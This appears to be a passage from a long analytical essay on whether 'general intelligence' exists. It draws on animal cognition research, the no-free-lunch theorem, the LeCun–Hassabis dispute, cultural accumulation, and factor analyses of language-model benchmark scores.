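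Across 62 species, all ten correlations between the five measures were positive, with an average of about 0.6. One component accounted for 65% of the variance. This average correlation is about three times the average Poirier and colleagues found, but the two can't be compared directly because Reader and colleagues calculated correlations across species, while those from most of the test batteries above are across individuals.

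They corrected for shared ancestry, because closely related species resemble one another and counting each as an independent case exaggerates the evidence. The component's share then fell to 53%, but all five measures still loaded on it. The component also remained when they excluded the great apes, whose behaviour observers might be quicker to call clever. A species' overall score predicted its performance in laboratory tests, accounting for 36% of the variation in one index. The size of its social group didn't predict its score. This is some evidence against the theory that primates became intelligent mainly by dealing with one another, although group size is a crude measure of social complexity.

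On average, apes scored highest, and the averages for Old World monkeys, New World monkeys and prosimians (a group that includes lemurs and lorises) didn't differ significantly. But some monkeys scored very well. In the simplest family tree that fits the scores, high general intelligence evolved separately at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. If that's right, intelligence didn't rise steadily towards humans.

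Dexterity may be a confound. Using tools, extracting food and finding new ways to do things are easier for a primate with nimble fingers. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* cites an earlier count of tool use in which chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchins accounted for 96% of the cases. But dexterity is a less obvious explanation for deception and social learning, which also correlated with the other behaviours. I think the evidence that some primate species do better across many kinds of behaviour is fairly strong, and stronger than the evidence for a general factor among individuals of most species.

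### Specialised and general mechanisms

Neither kind of correlation establishes how an animal's mind works. Some evolutionary psychologists think the mind is mostly a collection of modules, specialised mechanisms that each evolved to solve one problem. Food caching is one of the best examples supporting this view. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and depends on finding them months later. In 1995 Deborah Olson and colleagues compared nutcrackers with three species of jay, using computerised tests that didn't involve burying anything. The nutcrackers were best at remembering locations but had no advantage at remembering colours, although a better general memory should have helped with both.

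But a specialised mechanism can work with general learning. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays store peanuts and wax worms, which the jays prefer to peanuts. Jays that had learned from experience that worms rot looked for worms after 4 hours, but for peanuts after 124 hours. Jays whose worms had always been replaced with fresh ones still looked for worms after 124 hours. So the birds could combine a memory for caches, which may well be specialised, with a newly learned fact about worms.

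Rooks' tool use, by contrast, probably comes from a more general ability than a tool-use module. Reader and colleagues note that rooks use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild, and it's hard to see why they would have a module for something they don't do in the wild.

In *The evolution of general intelligence*, a review of these findings that drew dozens of commentaries, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016) concluded that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence. They also warned that, especially in primates, a statistical factor needs further tests before it is interpreted as general intelligence, and they proposed some of these tests.

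Burkart and colleagues distinguish two kinds of module by how an animal acquires them. A primary module develops automatically and has fixed content. An animal builds a secondary module by learning something until it becomes automatic, as people do with reading. Adults read words quickly and can't easily stop themselves, which makes reading look like a primary module, but writing is far too recent for a reading module to have evolved. A fast and inflexible skill in an adult animal might therefore be a product of general learning. To find out, researchers would have to watch the skill develop, or raise the animal without the usual experience. Burkart and colleagues think that both people and other vertebrates have both kinds of module, in proportions that vary widely between species.

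They also favour the theory that social learning was central to the evolution of general intelligence. On this view, young animals learn many of their survival skills with help from others, so the ability to learn a wide range of skills benefits them most when they have good role models.

Scott-Phillips and Barton (2017) made the most damaging objection, that the review confuses how specialised a mental process is with the statistical pattern of differences in behaviour. They wrote that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and that it tells us little about how minds work or evolved.

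The objection is logically sound. If a flock of birds had minds made up entirely of specialised modules, but parasites made some of the birds weak and slow at everything, their test scores would all correlate positively and a researcher would find a general factor. Conversely, if every bird had the same powerful, general learning mechanism, there might be no general factor, just as there was none in the town whose residents were all equally skilled. Reader and colleagues acknowledge that their own data can't exclude separate modules that evolved together.

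The correlations across 62 species are still evidence against the extreme view that every ability evolves independently of the others, because we wouldn't expect abilities that evolved that way to be correlated.

*A Modular Mind* separates the questions better, using individual results from seven primate species on 17 tasks. It found that species and type of task explained about equal shares of the variation in performance, while differences between individuals of the same species explained little. So some species did better overall, some differences were specific to one kind of task, and there was little sign of generally clever individuals. The tasks covered only a few areas, such as memory and self-control, and a wider set might not give the same proportions.

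### Animals and AI on the same tests

Comparisons between animals and machines are even more confounded than those between rats and mice, because animals and machines share no ancestry or body plan. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of machine intelligence*, made this comparison when the best-known AI systems played chess and Go. They defined general intelligence as the ability to use the same core set of mental resources on a wide range of tasks, and argued that AI fell far short of many animals. AlphaGo couldn't apply anything it had learned to another game. Systems that did well on broader tests, such as translation, typically used methods that didn't carry over to other problems.

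They suggested comparing animals and machines on abstract features of learning that don't require a particular kind of body: whether a system can transfer what it has learned to another field, whether it retains old skills when it learns new ones, and whether it can correct its own errors. In their view, AI was far behind animals on all of these measures.

Shevlin and colleagues also helped launch a more direct comparison, the Animal-AI Olympics. Competitors trained a program to move around a simulated three-dimensional arena with realistic physics, where it could collect rewards and had to avoid harmful objects. The organisers then tested it on unfamiliar tasks adapted from animal research. In one task, food rolls behind a barrier, and the program must look for it there. This tests object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. In a detour task, the direct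 route to the food is blocked, so the program has to move away from the food before it can reach it.

In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave a selection of these tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared their results with those of 30 AI systems, including the two best entries from the 2019 competition. The children and the AI systems did about equally well at simple navigation. The children did much better at detours and object permanence, and both groups did badly at using tools. These results fit the claim that the 2019 systems lacked some basic abilities, though the study compared them with children rather than with the animals that inspired the tests.

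Much of the 2019 argument about machines is now out of date. In 2020, GPT-3 was doing many different tasks with one set of weights. Shevlin and colleagues had acknowledged that larger networks and more computing power might be all that AI needed, but wrote that it was too early to tell.

Their point about retaining skills has held up better. Further training can still cause forgetting, as it did in some of the models trained on mathematics. A model also doesn't normally change its weights during a conversation, so anything it works out there is lost unless someone saves it as text, whereas a jay that learns that worms rot can use that fact days later.

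In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues also used the Animal-AI tasks to test language models. They let several models control the simulated agent by looking at images of the arena and writing short commands. The models completed some of the tasks without extra training, which was impressive for systems not built to move around, but children did better. Those models are two years old, so we can't tell from these results how current ones would do.

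It is also unclear what the failures meant. A model may correctly infer that the food is behind the wall but turn too far or not far enough, just as a mouse may remember where the platform is but swim badly. Success can mislead too, because a language model's training data probably included descriptions of detour and object-permanence experiments, information that jays don't have. Researchers could control for steering errors by giving each model a simple steering task, and for prior exposure by inventing tasks that don't resemble any published experiment.

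## In what sense humans are general

Steps 3 and 4 of the four-step argument take human intelligence as the standard example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks humans are a poor example because our intelligence is specialised and only seems general to us. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, disagrees, and the two argued about it publicly in December 2025. Part of their dispute depends on a theorem about learning that is easy to misread.

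### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a learner sees the correct yes-or-no answers for some items and must predict the rest. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, every learning method gets exactly half of the unseen answers right on average, if the average counts every possible pattern of answers equally.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull in colour, and smelly or odourless, which makes eight kinds. Suppose we have tried all but the two hot, bright kinds. The four cold kinds tasted bad, and the two hot, dull kinds tasted good. Most people would guess that the untried kinds are both tasty, since taste seems to depend on heat. But the rule "tasty if hot and dull" fits the six bowls as well as "tasty if hot" does. Each untried kind could be tasty or not, which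 leaves four possible patterns of answers, and three predictors would score on them as follows.

| True answers for the two untried kinds | Predicts yes, yes | Predicts no, no | Predicts yes, no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Yes, no | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| No, yes | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| No, no | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Predicting "no, yes" also averages 50%. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the number of patterns that still fit as k^(n−m), for n items with k possible answers each and m items already seen. Here that is 2^(8−6) = 4. Trying more bowls first wouldn't have helped, because any unseen bowl would still be a yes in half of the remaining patterns.

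The result depends on counting all patterns equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next answer is always fifty-fifty whatever came before, and no method can do well.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that the theorem, which he published in the 1990s, recommends counting all problems equally. He argues that a method does well only if it suits the problems it meets, and that knowing some problems are more common than others isn't enough to tell us which method that is. For example, scientists often choose between learning methods by testing each on held-back data and keeping the best. Someone who always kept the worst would do equally well across all possible problems. Nearly everyone still prefers to keep the best, which must reflect some belief about the world, but Wolpert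 thinks nobody has expressed that belief formally.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems share a kind of simplicity. A short rule accounts for many of the answers, so a computer can compress them. Almost none of the problems in the theorem's average are like that. Fewer than one in a million long sequences of yes-or-no answers can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Even if a learner had perfect scores on all of those rare problems, scoring 49.99995% instead of 50% on the rest would bring its average back down to 50%. A learner can therefore do well on problems with a pattern while doing only slightly worse than chance on problems where there was almost nothing to learn.

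Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a learner built for one field could work in others. They gave image-recognition networks tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on adverts, turning each column into a pixel. Although the resulting images looked nothing like photographs, the team could still prove upper limits on the networks' error on new cases, because the networks had learned simple rules. Untrained language models, whose weights are random, also gave higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones.

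Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already proposed a preference for simplicity as a universal bias that would work in every interesting field. Wolpert objects that arguments of this kind just assume a particular distribution of problems. As a matter of logic he is right, since nobody can prove in advance that the world is simple. But whether humans are general is a question about the world we live in, and the success of science is good evidence that many of its problems share structure. (A follower of David Hume would say that this evidence is itself inductive, but the same doubt applies to every empirical claim.)

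Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker version of the theorem that needs no averaging. For every method that learns from data alone, there is a problem on which it does badly and some other method does well.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and concludes that humans aren't general. No learner of this kind meets that standard, so it doesn't distinguish humans from the others. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing between them. But a rule for choosing between algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too.

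*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws the better conclusion that any claim of general learning presupposes some range of tasks. That range can still be enormous. A learner that could master every science, craft and game on Earth would be specialised compared with the set of all possible problems, but it would be odd to count that as a flaw.

### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that our own generality is an illusion. His main example was chess, which people play far worse than computers because we can't keep enough possible continuations in memory. The news site The Decoder covers the podcast remark and the exchange that followed in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

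LeCun had made the case in more detail in an earlier interview, which Yampolskiy quotes. He said that humans think they are general because they are general at everything they can apprehend and can't imagine tasks beyond their comprehension. He also imagined cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting its million fibres in a random order. The brain would still receive all the information, but he was sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the connections in the visual cortex are mostly local.

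This is a good example of specialisation, because a different kind of learner could solve the problem. Fibres from neighbouring points in the eye usually carry similar signals, so a program could reconstruct the original layout by recording which fibres tend to be active together. People adapt to goggles that turn the world upside down, but those goggles keep neighbouring points together. LeCun's prediction is plausible, though nobody has tested it.

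He has also argued that humans are specialised because the brain can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems, which is less convincing. A million fibres that are each on or off have 2^1,000,000 possible combinations, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) different rules for answering yes or no to each combination. The brain can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules. But a computer with 10¹⁵ bits for storing programs can be programmed to compute at most 2^(10¹⁵) of them, also a tiny fraction. By this argument every physical machine would be specialised, so it can't be used to compare how general humans and a chess program are.

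The chess example is about how well people play, but the dispute is about how many different things they can learn. Most people can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and learn to knit the following week. A chess program plays much better than they do but cannot learn to knit.

LeCun's claim about our blind spots is only partly right, since people have described many problems that they are bad at solving. Yampolskiy quotes Chollet's example of finding a route through a set of points. People are fairly good at finding the shortest route, but when asked for the longest they do worse than a simple program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Yampolskiy also lists programs that recover passwords from the sound of typing, or predict from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. People can't do these things unaided, but they thought of the problems and built the programs.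 There may well be other problems that nobody can conceive of, but we can't tell how many there are or whether they matter.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every environment that a computer could simulate. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the human brain and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, so in theory their architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

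A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one such machine can imitate any other if we write the other machine's rules on its tape. Apart from its limited memory, a 1980s home computer was universal in this sense, yet nobody would say it had general intelligence. It could run any program that fitted in its memory, but somebody had to write the program first. General intelligence must therefore depend on the ability to learn, which universality doesn't provide.

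Even with unlimited resources, no computer program can learn everything computable from examples alone. Given any program that always predicts the next item in a sequence of yeses and noes, a computer can generate a sequence by running that program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program gets every item wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument in 1963. If the brain works like a Turing machine, as Hassabis thinks, there is a sequence like this for the brain too. A teacher could tell the learner the rule for the sequence, but then the learner would be following instructions, which the home computer could also do.

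The argument also allows "enough time" without setting a limit, so it can't explain how people often find good solutions after a handful of attempts. A learner with unlimited time could test every possible program on the data. If the shortest program that works is 300 bits long, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs of that length, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Hassabis made a much better argument from what people have done. He finds it amazing that humans invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This argument doesn't depend on Turing machines, and it is compatible with everything LeCun said about how badly we play chess.

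### Replacing AGI with speed of adaptation

LeCun continued the argument with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) in the position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They reply to Hassabis that, even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, humans have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. They want the field to replace AGI as its goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to outperform humans at anything humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills.

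They expect the best systems to be specialists. In biology, an organism that can live in many environments rarely has the ideal traits for any of them. In machine learning, DeepMind's AlphaFold became very good at predicting protein shapes because its developers designed and trained it for that one job. They argue that an AI that also had to fold laundry would probably be worse at predicting protein shapes, unless it contained a specialised part for each task.

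Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, but it does little to support their argument. They restate it as the claim that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This may be true, but it is a different argument, because the theorem holds even for learners with unlimited energy. It also applies to specialists, so AlphaFold's learning method, too, averages 50% over all possible yes-or-no problems. Whether a specialist does better on real tasks depends on how much those tasks have in common. In the experiments with DeepMind's Gato, pre-training on many kinds of data made the network better at balancing a pole but worse at Atari boxing.

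Measuring the speed of learning has some of the same problems as measuring breadth. Suppose one system learns nine new tasks in an hour each but never learns the tenth, while another learns all ten in three hours each. Which adapts faster depends on how much the tenth task counts. Goldfeder and colleagues would count tasks that have "utility", but they don't define the term. Speed also depends on what a system already knows, which Chollet's formula is meant to account for.

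They acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's and object mainly to his use of the word "general". But almost anyone would call a system general if it could learn to beat humans at every human task, even if it had specialised parts.

Their emphasis on learning is more useful, and people who disagree strongly with LeCun about AI share it. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget in 2026: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect advanced AI to kill everyone and whose side of the debate LeCun dismisses, write in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that we should assess generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows.

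### More versatile than a chimpanzee

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with LeCun that human intelligence isn't universal, and they also mention that humans are weak at chess. They think generality comes in degrees. Humans are more general than mice, which can learn a maze but not much that is stranger or more complicated, and mice are presumably more general than Deep Blue.

Their main evidence is what people have done outside the conditions we evolved for. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can swim miles below the surface of the sea. Neither animal can do what the other does, but humans have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in machines they designed. Our ancestors never had to do either, so evolution can't have given us instincts for either.

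This sense of "general" is versatility, and many arguments about AI risk rely on it. Versatility is relative, so neither the no-free-lunch theorem nor the example of the scrambled optic nerve rules it out. To say that humans are far more versatile than chimpanzees, we only need to compare the two species on a wide range of real problems.

The comparison also seems to support a common cause. Humans are better than chimpanzees at sailing, metalwork, medicine and algebra, although evolution prepared neither species for any of them. It would be an odd coincidence if each advantage had a separate explanation, so these activities probably have some mental work in common, and changes in the human brain probably made us better at that work. There could be many such changes, including a bigger brain as well as new abilities.

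### How much of this is culture?

No individual has ever built an airliner from scratch. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance mainly to knowledge that accumulates over generations, and much less to individual intelligence. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. The explorers didn't know how to prepare it safely, and they grew weaker even when they had plenty to eat. Burke and Wills died. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The Yandruwandha had inherited a safer way to prepare nardoo, and there is no reason to think they were more intelligent than the explorers.

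Comparisons between apes and young children, who have had little time to absorb culture, also support Henrich. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The table shows the average share of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests (space, quantity, cause and effect) | 68% | 68% | 59% |
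| Social tests (such as learning from a demonstration) | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children were no better than chimpanzees at reasoning about the physical world, but about twice as good at the social tests. If humans had a large advantage in general problem-solving from early childhood, we would expect it to appear in the physical tests too. However, the children were much less mature than many of the apes, and their advantage could develop later. The testers were also human, which may have made the social tests harder for the apes.

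A simple model shows how a small mental difference could produce an enormous difference in achievement. Suppose each generation invents one useful technique and passes on a fraction r of the techniques it inherited. The number of techniques then settles at

1 ÷ (1 − r)

A species that passes on half of its techniques ends up with 2, while one that passes on 99% ends up with 100, although its members are no more inventive. Real inventions build on one another, so the true gap could grow even faster. The difference between a chimpanzee's termite stick and an aeroplane therefore doesn't show that individual humans are vastly better than chimpanzees at solving problems alone.

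The usual reply is that only human brains can accumulate culture in this way. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and three- and four-year-old children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. Only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage after 30 hours, and none of the capuchins had after 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. Only the children taught one another by talking, and those who received more help did better.

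Growing up among humans doesn't close the gap either. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. At first she was ahead of him in responding to spoken commands, but she never learned to say a word. Chimpanzees also can't use written culture, even when they have the same access to it as a student.

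This reply is right that culture can't explain human achievements without some difference in brains. But that difference could be either a better general ability to solve problems or a narrower set of skills for learning from others, such as imitation, teaching and language. Herrmann and Tomasello favour the second explanation, which also offers a common cause for our success at sailing, metalwork, medicine and algebra, since people learn all of them mainly from other people.

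Even so, those social skills let a child learn a very broad range of things. Evolution didn't prepare anyone for calculus, and a teenager who learns it from a teacher is showing versatility, just as the mathematician who invented it was. Henrich's evidence is therefore compatible with human versatility, but it shows that much of an individual's versatility is the ability to learn what others have worked out, and that a person's ability to solve new problems alone is far more modest than aeroplanes and submarines suggest.

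It is hard to say how much each ability contributed, partly because they may have evolved together. Burkart and colleagues favour a theory under which better social learning would also have led to greater general intelligence.

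## The general factor in language-model benchmarks

Step 2 of the four-step argument is the assumption that one capacity underlies a model's scores on many tasks. If so, a model that scores higher than others on one benchmark should usually score higher on other benchmarks too. Developers have released thousands of language models, so researchers can check this by treating the models as participants in a psychological study and the benchmarks as the tests.

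The scores do correlate, about twice as strongly as scores on human tests. Researchers disagree about why.

### Models as test-takers

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, with models ranging from 410 million to 530 billion weights. They found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). Models that scored higher on comprehension also tended to score higher on the other two factors, and to be larger. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the three-factor model fitted the scores poorly by the usual standards of social science, as Burnell's team had expected with so few language models.

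David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) took 3,862 models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They tried to sort the tests into broad abilities like those in Carroll's hierarchy, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. The data did fit a structure with one general factor, on which every test loaded heavily, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The average loading on the general factor was 0.81, which corresponds to about 66% of the variance.

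Ilić and Gignac thought this factor measured achievement, meaning what a system has learned, rather than intelligence. According to Krakauer, they found it similar to crystallised knowledge and saw little evidence of fluid reasoning. Their caution is sensible, because an exam score doesn't show whether a candidate worked out an answer or had seen it before, and language models are trained on a great deal of text.

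Three studies from 2026 use newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses the scores of 156 models from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a July 2026 copy of the same leaderboard. That copy covered 421 configurations, each a model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks.

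| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Average correlation | Share of variance, largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33% (of shared variance only) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | about 0.75 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | about 0.88 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 79% |

The two averages marked "about" follow from the size of the factor. The comparable figure for human tests is about 0.39.

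These samples overlap. Two of the studies use the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, and several others, including Kearns's, use Hugging Face's. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement across five independent samples would be.

### One factor or several?

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that the factor accounts for more variance than a single test contributes. Parallel analysis is usually stricter. The researcher shuffles the scores on each test, so that any correlation left is due to chance, and repeats this thousands of times. A factor counts only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of those from the shuffled scores.

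In one of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep the second factor, but parallel analysis discards it because shuffled scores gave a second eigenvalue above 1.92 5% of the time. Zhu cites a study of 60 models and 44 benchmarks that found eight factors using Kaiser's rule and a threshold for total variance. Parallel analysis kept one factor in Zhu's own data and in those of Haznitrama and colleagues. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), parallel analysis allowed up to three factors, although one factor explains almost 70% of the variance.

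Zhu therefore also tested prediction. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks, such as operating a computer through typed commands. Zhu left out each of these four in turn and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven. The simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the missing scores, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors' advantage was small but statistically reliable with linear prediction methods. The average did better with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall.

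Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, looked at answers to individual questions, from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly rises with

a × g + b × s − d

Here g is the model's general ability, s is its ability specific to that benchmark, and d is the question's difficulty. The numbers a and b describe how much the question depends on g and s, respectively.

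This structure reproduced the correlations well, but it predicted answers the team had held back only slightly better than a rival structure with six unrelated abilities and no general one. Both gave a correct answer a higher predicted chance of being correct than a wrong one about 95% of the time. Some of the more flexible structures also fitted well after the team randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, so a benchmark's name doesn't fully describe what its questions have in common.

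Ranking the models by the general factor, g, gave roughly the same order as the leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by g.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI has built an index on the assumption that one dimension is enough. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chooses the values that best reproduce the known results from

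expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If α is 1, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model two units more capable should score 88%. Because each benchmark shares some models with others, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if the two have no benchmark in common.

The assumption works well as a summary. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that scores predicted from the index closely match the real ones. In a separate analysis of 15 or 17 benchmarks (the page gives both numbers), Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare the order in which two benchmarks place the models. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (One paragraph swaps the last two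 figures, apparently by mistake.) The index itself had a median correlation of 0.90 with its benchmarks, though we would expect an index to correlate with the benchmarks used to calculate it.

The small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 weakens the claim that a model has "mathematical ability". Kearns explains that construct validity requires mathematics tests to correlate with one another, and to do so more strongly than they correlate with tests of other subjects, such as history. If scores on a mathematics test predict history scores almost as well as they predict other mathematics scores, we have little reason to treat mathematical ability as separate from being good at benchmarks.

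Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the index. Every benchmark had a positive weight on the first component, which accounted for about half the variance. That is a smaller share than in most of the studies in the table, most likely because Epoch's tests are more varied. They include games, video and computer-aided design as well as exam questions. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because many models had no scores on many of the tests. Epoch filled each gap using the scores of the five most similar models, which can make the benchmarks look more correlated than they are.

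### Why later and larger models are better at everything

In the example of the chimpanzees and lemurs, pooling two unequal groups produced a strong correlation that neither group showed alone. Pooling old and new language models can do the same, because newer models do better on almost every test.

We can calculate how much this matters. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at r, and release date explains a share d of the variation in each. The correlation that remains after removing the trend is

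(r − d) ÷ (1 − d)

In Krakauer's data, date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation, depending on the benchmark. If we take 60% as typical, two benchmarks that share only the trend would still correlate at 0.6. With five such benchmarks, the first component would account for 68% of the variance, more than it usually does in human tests.

Krakauer's benchmarks had more in common than that. Their average correlation should fall from about 0.88 to about 0.70 by this formula, and he found 0.71. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but it still passed parallel analysis.

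Zhu found a similar pattern in newer models, but with much more uncertainty. Release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Zhu extracted three factors to measure the leading factor's share of the shared variance, since a single factor would hold all of it by definition. That share fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after adjusting for date, but the 95% interval for the fall ran from −5 to +33 percentage points. With only one configuration per model, the estimated fall was 24 points.

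Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues combined scaling laws with component analysis. They reduced 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks to three components, the first of which explained about 80% of the variance. They could then use weaker models' results to predict how stronger models would do on more complex tasks.

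Kearns objects that a component of this kind mostly restates the model's size, and that the method ignores measurement error. Ordinary factor analysis allows for measurement error but leaves out size. His own method assumes that a model's size influences its abilities, that its abilities influence its scores, and that each score also contains some error. It removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

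According to Zhu, a single factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance in an ordinary factor analysis in the same thesis. Removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. So even among models of the same size, those that were better at one test tended to be better at others.

After controlling for who had submitted each model and how its developers had tuned it, Hardy and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of 1.05 in general ability on their scale. Five of the six benchmark-specific abilities changed by between −0.08 and +0.13. The sixth, specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, rose by 0.52.

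It isn't obvious that we should adjust for size or date. If developers give a network one general capacity by making it larger, then subtracting the effect of size removes that capacity too. Zhu makes a similar point about date, since newer models really are better and release date is a proxy for everything that improved them. The adjustments are still worth making, because if they made the factor disappear completely, it would have been only a shared trend. But they can't show whether larger or newer models have more of one ability or of many.

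### Shared data, known targets and copied models

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. As Krakauer points out, this alone could make their scores correlate. If one developer gathers more text than another, its model will probably train on more chemistry and more law. It may then do better on exams in both subjects without using a common mechanism for them.

Developers also know which benchmarks people will look at. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table of results on nineteen benchmarks. A company that wants good results throughout such a table has a reason to improve its model on every benchmark, and a company with more money can do more of that work. Nobody designs children to do well on a set of intelligence tests, although parents and schools sometimes try to raise their scores.

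Statistical methods for human tests usually assume that the people tested represent a wider population. Kearns doubts that language models have such a population. Companies may release only the models that did well on internal tests, and the models in use change so quickly that a factor found one year may not describe the next year's models.

Many leaderboard entries are also closely related because, as Hardy and colleagues note, developers produce them by fine-tuning, merging or compressing a small number of base models. If a hundred entries descend from one strong base model, they will all tend to do well on every test, but an ordinary correlation treats them as a hundred independent observations. A sample of 4,000 such models therefore contains far less information than a sample of 4,000 unrelated people.

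### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose while companies were all building larger versions of similar networks, and fell when they began to specialise. He divided the models by release date and analysed four benchmarks within each period.

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
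| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. But it contains only four models, and if four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would typically explain about 60% of the variance by chance. Krakauer accepts that there are too few data to confirm a second factor.

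Krakauer's better evidence comes from five benchmarks, on which the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 92% to 77% between the two earlier periods. Each of those periods had only seven models, so the fall could still be due to chance. It could also come from tests that had become too easy, a problem Krakauer himself describes. When most models score above 90%, the small differences between them are largely noise, which weakens correlations.

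The newer studies don't show the factor disappearing. Zhu's data come from well into the era of reasoning models, and the first component still explains 79% of the variance. However, the sample mixes models of different ages, which raises that figure.

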